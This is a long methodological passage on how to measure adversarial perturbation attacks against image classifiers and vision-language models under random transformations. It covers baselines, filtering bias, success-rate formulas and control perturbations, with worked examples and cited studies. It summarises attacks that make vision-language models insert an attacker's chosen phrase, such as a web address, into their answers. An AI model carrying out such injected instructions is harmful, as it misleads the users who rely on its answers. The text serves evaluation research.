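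An ordinary classifier has no text to use, so its lowest accuracy on transformed clean images is close to the rate of random guessing, which is 0.1% on ImageNet. *Beyond Lp Norms*, a study of 24 transformations by Sehwag, Stokes and Zhang, researchers at Princeton and Microsoft, reduced a ResNet-50 to that accuracy with coarse noise, although it took the worst of 50 draws for each image. A perturbation can push accuracy below the guessing rate, but the perturbation effect can't exceed the baseline, so if the baseline is 0.1%, even a perfect attack can lower accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points.

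A low baseline hides an effect well before that point. In the invented example, the perturbation causes a net loss of 30 out of 410 correct answers, or about 7%. Suppose much harsher transformations had left only 40 correct answers out of 500, a baseline of 8%. The same proportional loss would then be 3 answers, and accuracy would fall from 8% to 7.4%. That drop is too small to distinguish from random variation, so the evaluator might wrongly conclude that the perturbation had stopped working.

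The transformations can also be too weak. Suppose the only transformation is a rotation of up to 1 degree, and the classifier gets 458 of the 500 clean images right instead of 460. This baseline of 91.6% is high enough for a large drop in accuracy to show. But if accuracy on the perturbed images is 76%, the evaluator has learned only that the perturbation works on images that have hardly changed, and it might still fail when the images are rotated by 10 degrees.

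A high baseline does not by itself prove that a test is too easy. Athalye and colleagues reported that minor changes can stop a perturbation from working. Some of those changes may not reduce accuracy on clean photographs. Light compression, for example, is a sensible test for a website even if it leaves the baseline unchanged. The evaluator should worry when the baseline is near its maximum and the transformation ranges are narrower than the conditions in which the classifier would be used.

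### Setting the ranges

Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025), in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, used the classifier's limits to set one of their transformation ranges. They attacked traffic sign recognition by shining an infrared lamp through a printed film, which produces a pattern that is invisible to people but visible to many cameras. To make the attack work from a moving car, they optimised the pattern over random transformations, including changes in the apparent size of the sign.

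A sign far down the road covers so few pixels that the classifier can't read it even without an attack. Zimmer and colleagues looked for the smallest sign that the network still classified correctly, and set the minimum at 18 by 18 pixels. They based the other ranges on how signs and cameras are mounted. They allowed perspective changes of up to 35 degrees about each axis, and rotations of up to 6 degrees because signs sometimes hang slightly crooked. Their two classifiers scored 98.76% and 99.63% on untransformed images, so accuracy was high enough to reveal a large attack effect.

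The same rule suits an evaluator, because below the limit the classifier already misreads the clean sign, so an error there can't be blamed on the perturbation. However, Zimmer and colleagues do not state how accurate a classifier must be to count as still able to read a sign. Suppose a classifier scores 97% on signs 24 pixels wide, 91% at 18 pixels, 64% at 14 and 23% at 10. A threshold of 90% puts the limit at 18 pixels, while a threshold of 50% puts it at 14. The evaluator should choose the threshold first, then measure clean accuracy at each step of each operation, preferably on images outside the test set.

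Transformation ranges that are acceptable separately can be too harsh when combined. Engstrom and colleagues measured a standard ResNet-50 on ImageNet under random shifts of about 10% of the image size, random rotations of up to 30 degrees, and both together. Accuracy was 75.96% on untransformed images. It fell by 2.7 points with shifts, 8.1 points with rotations, and 12.6 points with both, which is more than the 10.8 points the separate drops add up to. After setting each range separately, the evaluator therefore needs to run all the operations together on clean images and narrow the ranges if accuracy is too low.

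The limit also depends on the classifier. A stronger network might read signs at 12 pixels, and if each network were tested over its own range, a comparison between them would mix the effect of the attack with the difference in ranges. Testing them all over a common range avoids this. If a real car will see signs at 12 pixels, the evaluator should still test that size but report it separately, with its own baseline, so that readers can see how many errors occur there without any attack.

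Physical tests also need a baseline. Zimmer and colleagues checked that the classifier still read each sign correctly under the infrared lamp without the perturbation, to rule out the light alone as the cause of the errors.

### Whether the label still holds

The baseline counts an error whenever the classifier's answer differs from the original label. This is fair only if the label still describes the transformed image. Mirroring turns a "keep right" sign into a "keep left" sign, so the baseline would count the correct answer, "keep left", as an error. Heavy blur can make an image unrecognizable even to people.

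Questions about pictures are even more sensitive to transformations. Rosenfeld and colleagues give the example "Is the squirrel climbing up?", where turning the picture can change the correct answer. Saxena and colleagues' models lost 6.9 points after left-right mirroring, and some of that loss could have the same cause if the questions ask which object is on the left.

Researchers often judge for themselves whether a transformation leaves the object recognisable. Sehwag and colleagues kept each parameter within bounds to avoid degrading the picture. Azulay and Weiss looked at pairs of images and noted that the objects remained as recognisable as before. Such a judgement is convincing for a one-pixel shift, but it would be weaker evidence for strong blur, because someone who has already seen the original knows what to look for.

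A small test with other people is more reliable. The evaluator can apply the harshest random transformations to 100 clean images and ask people who haven't seen the originals to pick the right label for each from a short list. A second group should label the untransformed images, because many people can't tell one ImageNet dog breed from another in any picture. If people score 96% on the originals and 94% on the transformed images, the labels are still valid, and a classifier that scores 60% on the transformed images is making real mistakes. If people's score on the transformed images falls to 65%, many of the labels are no longer valid and the range of transformations is too wide.

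### Average accuracy and the worst of many draws

Drawing one random transformation per image estimates average accuracy. Some researchers instead try $k$ draws on each image and count the image as correct only if the classifier labels it correctly under all of them. Engstrom and colleagues reported both measures for the ResNet-50 described above.

| Test on ImageNet | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Untransformed images | 75.96% |
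| One random shift and rotation | 63.39% |
| Worst of 10 random shifts and rotations | 47.83% |
| Worst of 775 combinations on a grid | 31.42% |

None of these images has an adversarial perturbation. If someone measured accuracy on perturbed images using the worst of 10 draws and compared it with the average accuracy on clean images, about 16 points of the difference would come from taking the worst draw. The clean arm has to use the same rule and number of draws as the perturbed arm.

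As in Athalye and colleagues' test, the failures are concentrated in certain images. Nearly 48% of images were classified correctly on all ten draws, whereas only about 1% would have been if every image had the same 63.39% chance on each draw, since $0.6339^{10} \approx 0.01$.

Sehwag and colleagues' main result is also a worst-case figure. With the worst of 50 random draws, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 68.4% to 21.4%, averaged over the 24 transformations. They do not report accuracy on a single random draw, so a reader can't tell how much of the fall comes from taking the worst. They also trained this network without the usual random changes to the training images. When they trained it on randomly transformed images, the average worst-case accuracy rose to 50.0%.

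Worst-case accuracy cannot rise as the evaluator tries more draws, but it may level off. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) found that accuracy fell only slightly further when it replaced a grid of 775 shifts and rotations with one of 7,500. A grid can cover shifts and rotations well because they have just three parameters, but no grid could cover random noise, which has a separate value for every pixel.

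The gap between average and worst-case accuracy under shifts persists in newer models. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) tested XCiT-Small, a vision transformer that scores 82.0% on ImageNet. A random shift left 91.4% of its predictions unchanged, so its average accuracy after a shift was at least 73.4%, and probably higher, because some of the changes will have corrected errors. Its accuracy at the worst whole-pixel shift was 70.9%. A version redesigned to handle shifts better scored 81.8% on untransformed images and 81.3% at the worst shift.

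Rosenfeld and colleagues tested vision-language models on eight sideways shifts of each picture, of up to 16 pixels. GPT-4o (May 2024 version) changed its answer on 8% of the shifted copies, and at least once for 19% of the pictures. The figures for Gemini 2.0 Flash were 7% and 17%. In *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026), Qwen3-VL-2B, a small newer model, changed its answer for 37.6% of images under at least one of several harmless changes. Quoting the last figure as an error rate under random transformation exaggerates the problem, because it treats every change of answer as an error and takes the worst of several attempts.

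Average accuracy is the right baseline for a claim about how a perturbation works under random conditions. Worst-case accuracy suits a different kind of claim, such as one about an attacker who can choose the angle at which a camera sees a sign.

### The filtering error

Wang and colleagues discarded images that the classifier got wrong before the attack. Doing this causes a new problem if the evaluator checks each image under one random transformation and then tests it under another. The classifier got all the kept images right under the first transformation, but its accuracy on them under the second will be below 100% even without a perturbation.

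Suppose a classifier gets one image right on every draw of the random transformation, a second on half of all draws and a third on none. A check that keeps only the images classified correctly on a single draw always keeps the first, keeps the second half the time and never keeps the third. On average, it keeps 1.5 images, of which 1.25 are classified correctly on a fresh draw, so accuracy on the kept images is 83%. The other 17% are errors on the second image, which passed the check by luck.

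In general, let $p$ be an image's chance of a correct answer on a random draw. The image passes the check with probability $p$, and it both passes and is correct on a fresh draw with probability $p^2$. If $p$ has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ across images, the expected accuracy of the kept images on a fresh draw is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[p^2]}{\mathbb{E}[p]} = \frac{\mu^2 + \sigma^2}{\mu}.$$

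Athalye and colleagues' unperturbed images had a mean accuracy of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.364. The formula gives

$$\frac{0.70^2 + 0.364^2}{0.70} = \frac{0.490 + 0.132}{0.70} \approx 0.89.$$

Accuracy on a fresh draw is therefore about 89% even without a perturbation. An evaluator who assumed 100% would wrongly attribute the 11-point drop to the perturbation.

The size of the error depends on how the failures are spread across images. If the classifier got 70% of the images right on every draw and the rest wrong on every draw, the error would be zero. If every image had a 70% chance of being classified correctly on each draw, the check would remove images only by chance, and the error would be 30 points.

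Two draws of the random transformations on the clean images are enough to measure the false drop. Suppose that in the invented example the classifier gets 410 of the 500 images right on the first draw, and 369 of those 410 right on the second. The false drop is 41 of those 410 images, or 10%, which is larger than the 6-point perturbation effect the test is meant to detect.

A stricter check helps only partly. An image that the classifier gets right on 90% of random draws has about a 35% chance of passing ten checks in a row, and the classifier will still get it wrong on one test draw in ten, on average. The stricter check also throws out more of the difficult images.

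Filtering on the test draws themselves is no better. Suppose the clean and perturbed arms both score 410 out of 500, but each is correct on 20 images that the other gets wrong, so the perturbation effect is zero. If the evaluator keeps only the 410 images classified correctly in the clean arm, the perturbed arm scores 390 out of 410, and the perturbation appears to have fooled the classifier on 5% of them. This happens because the filter removes the 20 images that only the perturbed arm got right. Success rates restricted to correctly classified images can have this flaw.

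The simplest remedy is to keep every image and measure clean accuracy on the test draws. The baseline is then 70% with Athalye and colleagues' figures. If computing a perturbation for every image would take too long, the evaluator can filter on a separate set of draws, with "filter" instead of "final test" in the seed, and then test both the clean and perturbed images on the test draws. The kept images have a baseline of about 89%, so a perturbed accuracy of 80% would mean an effect of 9 points, not 20. That result applies only to the kept images, which the classifier classifies more reliably than the rest.

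## Choosing the measure of fooling

Once the classifier has labelled every arm under the same draws, the evaluator has to reduce the labels to a single number. Published tests do this in at least five ways. On the invented example, these five methods give results ranging from 6% to 67%.

In the example, the classifier correctly labels 460 of the 500 clean images before any transformation, but only 300 (60%) of the perturbed ones. After the transformations, the clean and perturbed copies of each image compare as follows.

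| After transformation | Perturbed copy right | Perturbed copy wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clean copy right | 370 | 40 |
| Clean copy wrong | 10 | 80 |

Fifty of these images are discordant pairs, meaning that the classifier gets one copy right and the other wrong under the same draw.

### Five measures on the same 500 images

Let $c_i$ equal 1 if the classifier gives the clean copy of image $i$ its true label under the draw $t_i$, and 0 otherwise. Let $a_i$ be the same for the perturbed copy. The accuracy drop is

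$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i-a_i)=\frac{410-380}{500}=6\%.$$

When both arms use the same randomly drawn transformations, the difference in accuracy between them is the effect of the perturbation. This difference is a net figure. The perturbed arm misclassifies 40 images that the unperturbed arm gets right, but it also gets 10 right that the unperturbed arm misclassifies, which leaves a net loss of 30 images.

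The label-change rate ignores the true label and counts every image whose two copies get different labels. Suppose that 35 of the 80 images with both copies wrong get a different wrong label when perturbed. If $f$ is the classifier's label, then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[f(t_i(x'_i))\neq f(t_i(x_i))\big]=\frac{40+10+35}{500}=17\%.$$

This is nearly three times the accuracy drop computed from the same labels. It can never be smaller than the accuracy drop, and it is useful for photographs that have no reliable true label. But it is weak evidence of fooling because it also counts changes from one wrong label to another.

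Many papers instead report a success rate among correctly classified images:

$$\frac{\sum_i c_i(1-a_i)}{\sum_i c_i}=\frac{40}{410}=9.8\%.$$

*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models* (2017), which put posters and stickers on road signs, uses a targeted version. It counts a photograph of the altered sign only if the classifier correctly classifies the clean sign from the same distance and angle, so an error caused by distance alone doesn't count as a success. But the formula has the filtering flaw described earlier, since it discards the 10 images that are classified correctly only in the perturbed arm.

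For a targeted attack there is also the target rate. Suppose that the attacker chose a similar-looking wrong class for each image, and that the classifier gives that label to 45 of the transformed perturbed images. The target rate is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}C\big(t_i(x'_i),\,y_{adv,i}\big)=\frac{45}{500}=9\%.$$

The targeted and untargeted success rates can differ a lot. The road-sign researchers photographed an altered "Right Turn" sign from 15 positions. The classifier read it as the target, "Stop", in 11 photographs and as another wrong sign in the other 4. Any of these errors could be dangerous for a car. The targeted success rate was 73%, and the untargeted rate was 100%.

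The fifth measure, the destruction rate, is the share of successful attacks that stop working after the transformation. If $c_i^0$ and $a_i^0$ are the results for the untransformed copies, it is

$$d=\frac{\sum_i c_i^0\,(1-a_i^0)\,a_i}{\sum_i c_i^0\,(1-a_i^0)}.$$

In the example, the untransformed perturbation fools the classifier on 165 images whose clean versions it classifies correctly. The perturbation also corrects the classifier's errors on 5 other images, so the number of correct classifications falls by only 160. After transformation, the classifier still gets 55 of the 165 wrong and 110 right, so $d = 110/165 = 67\%$.

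The accuracy drop is the safest main figure for a claim that a perturbation lowers accuracy under random transformations. The four counts in the table should go with it so that readers can work out the success rate and see how much cancels out in the net figure. A claim that the attacker controls the label also needs the target rate. The destruction rate has a gap, visible in the experiment that introduced it, even though it seems to be the most direct measure of whether an attack survives.

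### Adversarial images on office paper

In *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) tested whether perturbations that were not designed to withstand being photographed still fool a classifier afterwards. They attacked Inception v3 with three methods, capping the change to each colour value at 2, 4, 8 or 16 on the 255-point scale. The "fast" method changes every colour value once, up or down by the full cap, in whichever direction makes the true label less likely. The "basic iterative" method takes many steps of size 1 and stays within the cap. The "least likely class" method takes similar small steps towards the label that the classifier rates least probable for that image.

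The researchers printed each clean image and its adversarial copy on the same sheet, using an ordinary office printer, with QR codes in the corners. They then photographed the sheets with a handheld phone in normal indoor light, without carefully controlling angle or distance. A program located the codes, straightened the page and cropped out each image. If it missed a code, the researchers discarded the whole photo. These discards usually removed 3% to 6% of the images. Because both copies of an image were on one sheet, they had nearly the same lighting, angle and blur, much as the two arms of a simulated test share the same randomly drawn transformation.

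For each method and cap, they ran two experiments. The average case used 102 randomly chosen images. The prefiltered case used 102 images that favoured the attacker. Before printing, the classifier labelled the clean version of each image correctly, its top five guesses for the adversarial version did not include the true label, and it was at least 80% confident in its top label. The table gives accuracies for some of the combinations.

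| Method and cap | Sample | Clean, file | Perturbed, file | Clean, photo | Perturbed, photo | Destruction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, 16 | Average | 85.3% | 36.3% | 79.8% | 36.4% | 12.5% |
| Basic iterative, 16 | Average | 81.4% | 28.4% | 72.9% | 49.0% | 40.4% |
| Least likely, 16 | Average | 79.4% | 1.0% | 71.1% | 60.0% | 72.2% |
| Least likely, 4 | Average | 80.4% | 9.8% | 76.8% | 75.8% | 90.3% |
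| Fast, 16 | Prefiltered | 100% | 0% | 81.8% | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| Basic iterative, 16 | Prefiltered | 100% | 0% | 93.3% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| Least likely, 16 | Prefiltered | 100% | 0% | 95.8% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Least likely, 2 | Prefiltered | 100% | 0% | 92.2% | 93.1% | 93.1% |

The crude fast method held up best when the images were printed and photographed. The least-likely-class method fooled the classifier almost every time on the digital files, but lost most of its effect in the photographs. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that the iterative methods depend on subtler patterns, which this process is more likely to destroy.

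They also say that an attacker using the fast method with a cap of 16 could expect about two-thirds of the photographed images to get a wrong label. That is true, but the classifier also misread 20% of the clean photos, so the effect of the perturbation is about 43 percentage points. This is still large and supports their main conclusion that some attacks work through a camera.

### Errors that pass for surviving attacks

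The last row of the table is harder to defend as any kind of success. Its destruction rate of 93.1% implies that 6.9% of the attacks survived, but the classifier also misread 7.8% of the clean photos from the same experiment. Photographing alone therefore caused at least as many errors as the perturbation supposedly did. With a cap of 4 in the average case, about 10% of the attacks apparently survived, yet accuracy was only 1 percentage point lower on perturbed photos than on clean ones.

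The formula allows this because it includes the clean image before transformation and the perturbed image before and after it, but not the clean image after it. If the transformation makes an image unreadable, the classifier misclassifies the perturbed copy and the attack counts as surviving. If the transformation turned every image black, the classifier would misclassify almost all of them and the destruction rate would be close to zero, as if almost every attack had survived.

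In the 500-image example, 55 of the 165 attacks seem to survive. Suppose that the classifier also gets the transformed clean copy wrong for 25 of the 165, and that these are all among the 55. Only 30 images are left for which the perturbation makes the difference. Among the 140 images whose clean copy stays readable, the attack fails on 110, so a corrected destruction rate would be

$$\frac{\sum_i c_i^0(1-a_i^0)\,c_i\,a_i}{\sum_i c_i^0(1-a_i^0)\,c_i}=\frac{110}{140}=79\%.$$

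The corrected rate still leaves out part of the attack's effect. The transformed perturbation fools the classifier on 40 images, 10 of which are not among the original 165. An attack that works only after a transformation such as shrinking would not appear in either version of the destruction rate.

The missing term may also explain part of a result that surprised Kurakin and colleagues. For the iterative methods, attacks on prefiltered images were often easier to destroy than attacks on randomly chosen ones (the average case), although the researchers had picked the prefiltered attacks for their strength. They attribute this to very confident attacks relying on especially delicate patterns. But the prefiltered images were also easier to classify. For the least-likely-class method with a cap of 16, photographing made the classifier fail on about 4% of the clean prefiltered images, and on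 roughly a tenth or more of the clean random images it had classified correctly as files. The extra failures among the random images count as surviving attacks, which lowers the average-case destruction rate. This could account for around 6 of the 15 points between the two destruction rates, leaving most of the gap to the researchers' explanation.

Errors of this kind nearly always lower the destruction rate, so high rates are more trustworthy than low ones. In a separate experiment on 1,000 images, Kurakin and colleagues found that blur, noise and JPEG compression destroyed up to 80% or 90% of the iterative attacks. A clean term would probably raise those figures. Changes in brightness and contrast destroyed fewer than 5% of the fast and basic iterative attacks. That low figure is also believable, because transformation errors could explain a 95% survival rate only if the classifier failed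 on very many transformed clean images.

Later work used the destruction rate unchanged. In *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2018) used it to compare attacks under rotation, noise, blur and compression, and found that their own method produced more robust perturbations. The problem affects this ranking less than the rates themselves, because they tested every method under the same transformations. It can still affect the ranking, since each method fools the classifier on a different set of images, and some sets may be harder to classify than others.

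### The two-by-two comparison

Reporting all four accuracies avoids the gap. In the example they are:

| | Clean | Perturbed | Cost of the perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untransformed | 92% | 60% | 32 points |
| Transformed | 82% | 76% | 6 points |

The perturbation lowers accuracy by 32 points before transformation and by 6 after it. The difference of 26 points is the interaction, the amount by which the transformations change the perturbation's effect. Measuring only the perturbed images would understate the interaction as 16 points, the rise in their accuracy from 60% to 76%. It would miss the 10 points of accuracy that the same transformations remove on clean images.

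The 6 points estimate how much harm the perturbation does under the transformations, and the 26 points, the interaction, estimate how much the transformations weaken it. An attack optimised over random transformations might lower accuracy by 40 points without them and 38 points with them, so its effect under the transformations would be very large but the interaction would be only 2 points. Estimating the interaction requires four measured accuracies instead of two, so it usually needs more images for the same precision.

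The size of the interaction, and sometimes its direction, depends on the scale. Suppose a perturbation lowers accuracy from 90% to 60% on untransformed images, and from 30% to 15% under very harsh transformations. In percentage points, the drop in accuracy halves, from 30 to 15. As a share of the accuracy without the perturbation, it rises from a third to a half. An evaluator using percentage points could therefore report that the transformations weaken the attack, while one using proportional loss could report that they strengthen it. Percentage points are better for estimating how many extra errors a system will make. Proportional loss is closer to the success rate among correctly classified images, and is better for estimating how vulnerable the remaining correct answers are. The evaluator should choose the scale before seeing the results.

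In the 500-image example, the choice of scale affects the size of the interaction but not its existence. The transformations lower accuracy on clean images from 92% to 82% and raise it on perturbed ones from 60% to 76%. Any scale that preserves the order of accuracies will still show a fall for clean images and a rise for perturbed ones, so the two effects will differ. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) found the same pattern in detectors of generated images. Compression and blur made the detectors worse on unattacked images. On attacked images, light JPEG compression at quality 90 made them slightly better, presumably because it damaged the perturbation more than the picture. With stronger compression, the harm to the picture outweighed that benefit.

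The two-by-two comparison doesn't show why the perturbation lowers accuracy less under random transformations. The transformations may have broken up the attacker's pattern, as with the 110 images in the example on which the classifier recovers. They may also have made the classifier fail, even without the perturbation, on images where the perturbation would otherwise have fooled it, as with the 25 images in the example.

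### What counts as chance for a target rate

The proper baseline for the target rate is how often the classifier gives the attacker's label to clean images under the same draws. In the example, a target rate of 9% means 45 hits in 500 images. If the classifier also gives the attacker's label to 12 of the 500 clean images, or 2.4%, that leaves 33 hits, or 6.6 percentage points, attributable to the perturbation. A baseline of one in 1,000 would be right only for a classifier that picked among its 1,000 classes at random. It would amount to half an image in 500, so nearly all 45 hits would be wrongly attributed to the attack.

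The clean rate is so high in this example because the attacker chose similar-looking classes, and classifiers mostly confuse things that look alike. Kurakin and colleagues targeted the least likely class for this reason. They note that an untargeted attack on ImageNet may only make the classifier mistake one breed of sled dog for another. A classifier may well label a transformed clean image of a husky as a malamute, but hardly ever as an airplane.

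If the evaluator draws each target at random from the $K-1$ wrong classes, the expected chance level is the classifier's error rate divided by $K-1$. With 18% errors and 1,000 classes, that is about 0.02%, well below $1/K$, which is 0.1%. Athalye and colleagues, who drew their targets at random, measured 0.01% on their original images. So the chance level for one classifier can be far above or far below $1/K$, depending on who chose the targets and how.

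The transformations can also change how often the classifier predicts the target class. If heavy blur makes it label many pictures "jellyfish", any attack with that target will gain hits from the blur. When one patch has the same target for every image, the evaluator should also leave out images that really show the target class, because a hit on those images is a correct answer.

Wu and colleagues tested targeted attacks on networks that the attacker had not used and found that the target hardly ever became the top label, so they counted an attack as successful if the target was among the classifier's top five labels. Clean images will also have a given label in the top five more often than in first place, so the baseline rate for clean images must use the same top-five rule.

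Some accidental hits don't appear in tests on clean images. In the road-sign tests, the classifier labeled every clean sign correctly, so the chance level was zero for any target. Yet it classified 3 of the 15 photographs of the altered "Right Turn" sign as "Added Lane", another warning sign, which was not the target. The researchers suggest that warning signs look so similar that small perturbations are enough to confuse the classifier. An attacker who had named "Added Lane" as the target might have claimed a 20% success rate with much the same perturbation. A control perturbation is needed to rule out this kind of accidental success.

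### Success by location

For a patch, the position is part of the draw, and an average over positions can hide most of what happens. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* measures success separately for each position, and publishes the results as a dataset called PatchMap. For a patch centred at $(u,v)$, the success rate is

$$S(u,v)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i\ \text{with the patch at}\ (u,v))\neq y_i\big],$$

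where the sum covers the $N$ images that the classifier gets right without a patch. The photograph itself stays unchanged, so the baseline for these images is exactly 100%.

The table shows results for ResNet-50 and two patches 50 pixels wide, named after their target classes. In the middle column, the patch sits where it covers the most of an object, as located by a second network.

| Patch | Random position | Over the object | At least one position |
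|---|---|---|---|
| "Plate" | 39% | 46% | 84% |
| "Electric guitar" | 32% | 36% | 94% |

The "plate" patch is better at a random position, but the "electric guitar" patch is better if the attacker can pick the best position for each image, so neither is stronger in general. The last column gives the worst case over many positions, and it reaches 69% and 71% even for patches only 10 pixels wide. The paper gives the area of these small patches as barely 2% of the image, but 10 by 10 pixels is 0.2% of a 224 by 224 image.

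Two things limit what these rates can show. First, the full grid of 50,000 images, ten patches and three sizes would need about 19 billion predictions, but the paper reports about 110 million, so the results must cover only a small part of the images or positions. Second, each patch has a target class, but the success rate counts any wrong label, so the gain from placing the patch over the object may come simply from hiding the object. PatchMap stores the predicted class for every position it covers, so anyone could use the same data to compute how often the classifier predicts the target class.

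### When the answer is a sentence

A vision-language model often describes a picture in its own words, so the evaluator has no single label to compare and must decide when two sentences count as the same answer. Asking the model to choose from a fixed list of labels avoids this problem and makes all the measures above usable. If the claim is about free descriptions, the evaluator needs to count separately how often the answer changes and how often it matches the attacker's target, because the two counts can differ enormously.

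In *VisInject*, Liu and Lao (2026) tried to make four open models include a chosen phrase, such as a web address, in their answers to harmless questions about a picture. They collected 6,615 pairs of answers, one to the clean image and one to the perturbed image. A text-comparison program found a change in 66.4% of the pairs. A language model acting as judge found content related to the chosen phrase in 50 of the answers to perturbed images (0.76%), and the phrase itself in only 2. Reporting 66.4% as the attack's success rate would overstate the attacker's control almost ninetyfold.

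Even the 66.4% is far from any single model's rate, because BLIP-2 gave unchanged answers in all 2,205 of its pairs, while the other models changed theirs in at least 99%. A rate that close to 100% is a reason to suspect the measure, since a single different word counts as a change. The judge rated 46.6% of the answers substantially or completely different. Liu and Lao checked the judge against what they call a human labeller, but this was another language model, Claude Opus 4.7. The two agreed well (a kappa of 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). This shows that two models apply the instructions similarly, which is weaker evidence than agreement with people would be.

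A model may also word its answer differently each time it sees the same image. *MAA* (2025) allows for this by comparing each perturbed answer with clean answers from several runs. It also measures the similarity between randomly shuffled answers to clean images, to show how low the score falls for unrelated images. An evaluator could also compare two answers to the same clean image, to see how high the score gets when the image hasn't changed.

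Other tests give the attacker a target picture and count a success when the model's description of the perturbed image resembles its description of the target. In *Beyond Random Starts*, Shahgir, Khan and colleagues (2026) used a language model as a judge to rate that resemblance from 0 to 1, and counted 0.5 or more as a success. One of their attacks succeeded on 72.6% of images, averaged over six models. When a different judge rated the same descriptions, the success rate was 82.4%. The two judges ranked the pairs of descriptions very similarly (a correlation of 0.94), but the second judge's scores were about 0.12 higher on average, which lifted many pairs over the threshold.

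The threshold varies between papers. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) counts a score of 0.3 or higher as a success. Shahgir and colleagues told their judges that a score between 0.3 and 0.5 means two descriptions share a general theme but differ in content. Two pictures of different animals in a field might qualify without any attack.

Differences in success rate between conditions depend less on the choice of judge than the success rates do. When Shahgir and colleagues improved the attack's starting point, its success rate rose by 3.7 points with the first judge and 2.9 with the second, although the rates from the two judges differed by about 10 points. For a test under random transformations, the evaluator should therefore also give the judge the descriptions of the transformed clean images, with the same instructions and threshold, and subtract their success rate from that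 of the transformed adversarial images.

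## Comparing with harmless perturbations of the same size

In the invented example, accuracy under the random transformations is 82% on clean images and 76% on perturbed ones. To learn whether this 6-point drop depends on the attacker's pattern, the evaluator also tests every image with a control perturbation. The evaluator makes this control by turning each adversarial perturbation upside down before adding it to the image.

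Suppose the classifier labels 400 of the 500 control images correctly (80%) under the same draws. Let $b_i$ equal 1 if it gets the control copy of image $i$ right, with $c_i$ and $a_i$ for the clean and adversarial copies as before. Then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i-a_i)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i-b_i)+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(b_i-a_i)=2\%+4\%.$$

A harmless control perturbation of the same size accounts for 2 of the 6 points of lost accuracy. The other 4 are the specific effect, which is accuracy under the control perturbation minus accuracy under the adversarial one.

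The target rate needs the same comparison. In the example, the classifier gives the attacker's label to 45 of the perturbed images and 12 of the clean ones. If it also gives that label to 14 of the control images, the attacker's pattern accounts for 31 of the 45, rather than the 33 obtained by subtracting the clean count.

The split into 2 and 4 is only as reliable as the control. A control that does too little damage makes the attack look more effective than it is, and one that does too much hides a real effect.

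### Random noise and shuffled pixels

Adding random noise of equal size tests the simplest rival explanation, that the classifier fails merely because the pixel values changed. Matching the attack's maximum change per colour value is not enough, because the noise can still be smaller overall. Suppose the adversarial perturbation moves every colour value up or down by 16 steps. Noise drawn uniformly between −16 and 16 has the same maximum, but its root-mean-square size is $16/\sqrt{3}$, or about 9.

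A better method is to compute the root-mean-square size of each image's adversarial perturbation and move every colour value of that image by this amount, with a random sign. The noise has the same overall size as the perturbation and never exceeds the cap. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) matches sizes image by image in a comparison of two attacks. The researchers measured the total change made by each successful perturbation from one attack and set that amount as the other attack's limit on the same image.

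Two perturbations of equal size can differ in size after a transformation. Suppose a random transformation halves the image's width and height by averaging each 2×2 block of pixels. Independent noise partly cancels within each block and ends up half as large, while a blotchy pattern that is uniform within each block keeps its full size. Optimising over random transformations favours patterns that survive them, so noise will often be too weak a control. The evaluator can check this by measuring the size of $t(x')-t(x)$ for both the adversarial perturbation and the noise.

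To make a shuffled control, the program moves the pixels of the adversarial perturbation to random positions, keeping each pixel's three colour values together. The control therefore has the same size as the perturbation by any measure, and the same average colour. This means it can rule out a change in overall brightness or colour as the explanation, which noise with random signs cannot do. But shuffling turns any blotchy pattern into fine grain, so the control has the same weakness as that noise when the image is shrunk.

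### Turning the perturbation upside down

Flipping the perturbation upside down keeps its blotches and edges, and its statistics stay nearly identical, but its parts no longer line up with the parts of the image. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) used this control in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. They showed people images for about 63 milliseconds and asked whether each contained, for example, a cat or a dog. They included images with flipped perturbations to check whether people might do worse on adversarial images merely because the perturbation makes them harder to see.

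They computed the perturbations against ten networks together, changing each pixel by at most 32 intensity levels, and first tested them on two held-out networks. Across three pairs of animals or vegetables, the held-out networks' accuracy was between 6% and 17% on adversarial images and between 85% and 95% on images with the same perturbation flipped upside down. The size of the perturbation alone therefore doesn't explain most of the drop in accuracy.

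Elsayed and colleagues justify the control by reporting that the flipped perturbation changed fewer than 1.5% of the held-out networks' predictions. That number seems to count only switches to the attacker's class, because up to 15% of the answers under the flipped perturbation were wrong. Their tables give clean accuracy for ImageNet as a whole but not for these images, so it is hard to tell how many of those errors the flipped perturbation caused. This uncertainty matters little when the gap is 70 points or more, but it would matter in a test where the whole effect is 6 points.

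The effect on people was much weaker. For cats and dogs, 22 of 35 subjects were less accurate on adversarial images than on images with the flipped perturbation. The counts were 16 of 24 for spiders and snakes, and 23 of 32 for broccoli and cabbage.

Elsayed and colleagues added a control for targeted attacks. They took an image that showed neither a cat nor a dog, such as an image of an airplane, perturbed it towards "cat" or "dog", and made people choose between the two. Each label was the target equally often, so if the perturbation only degraded the image, people would choose the target half the time. They chose it significantly more often in all three groups. The same design works for a classifier if we perturb each image once towards each of two wrong classes and check which of the two scores higher each time.

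Flipping the perturbation vertically gives a safer control than flipping it left to right, because many classifiers are trained on mirrored photographs and may respond to a mirrored pattern much as they do to the original. Flipping also works poorly when the pattern is symmetrical.

### A perturbation computed for another image

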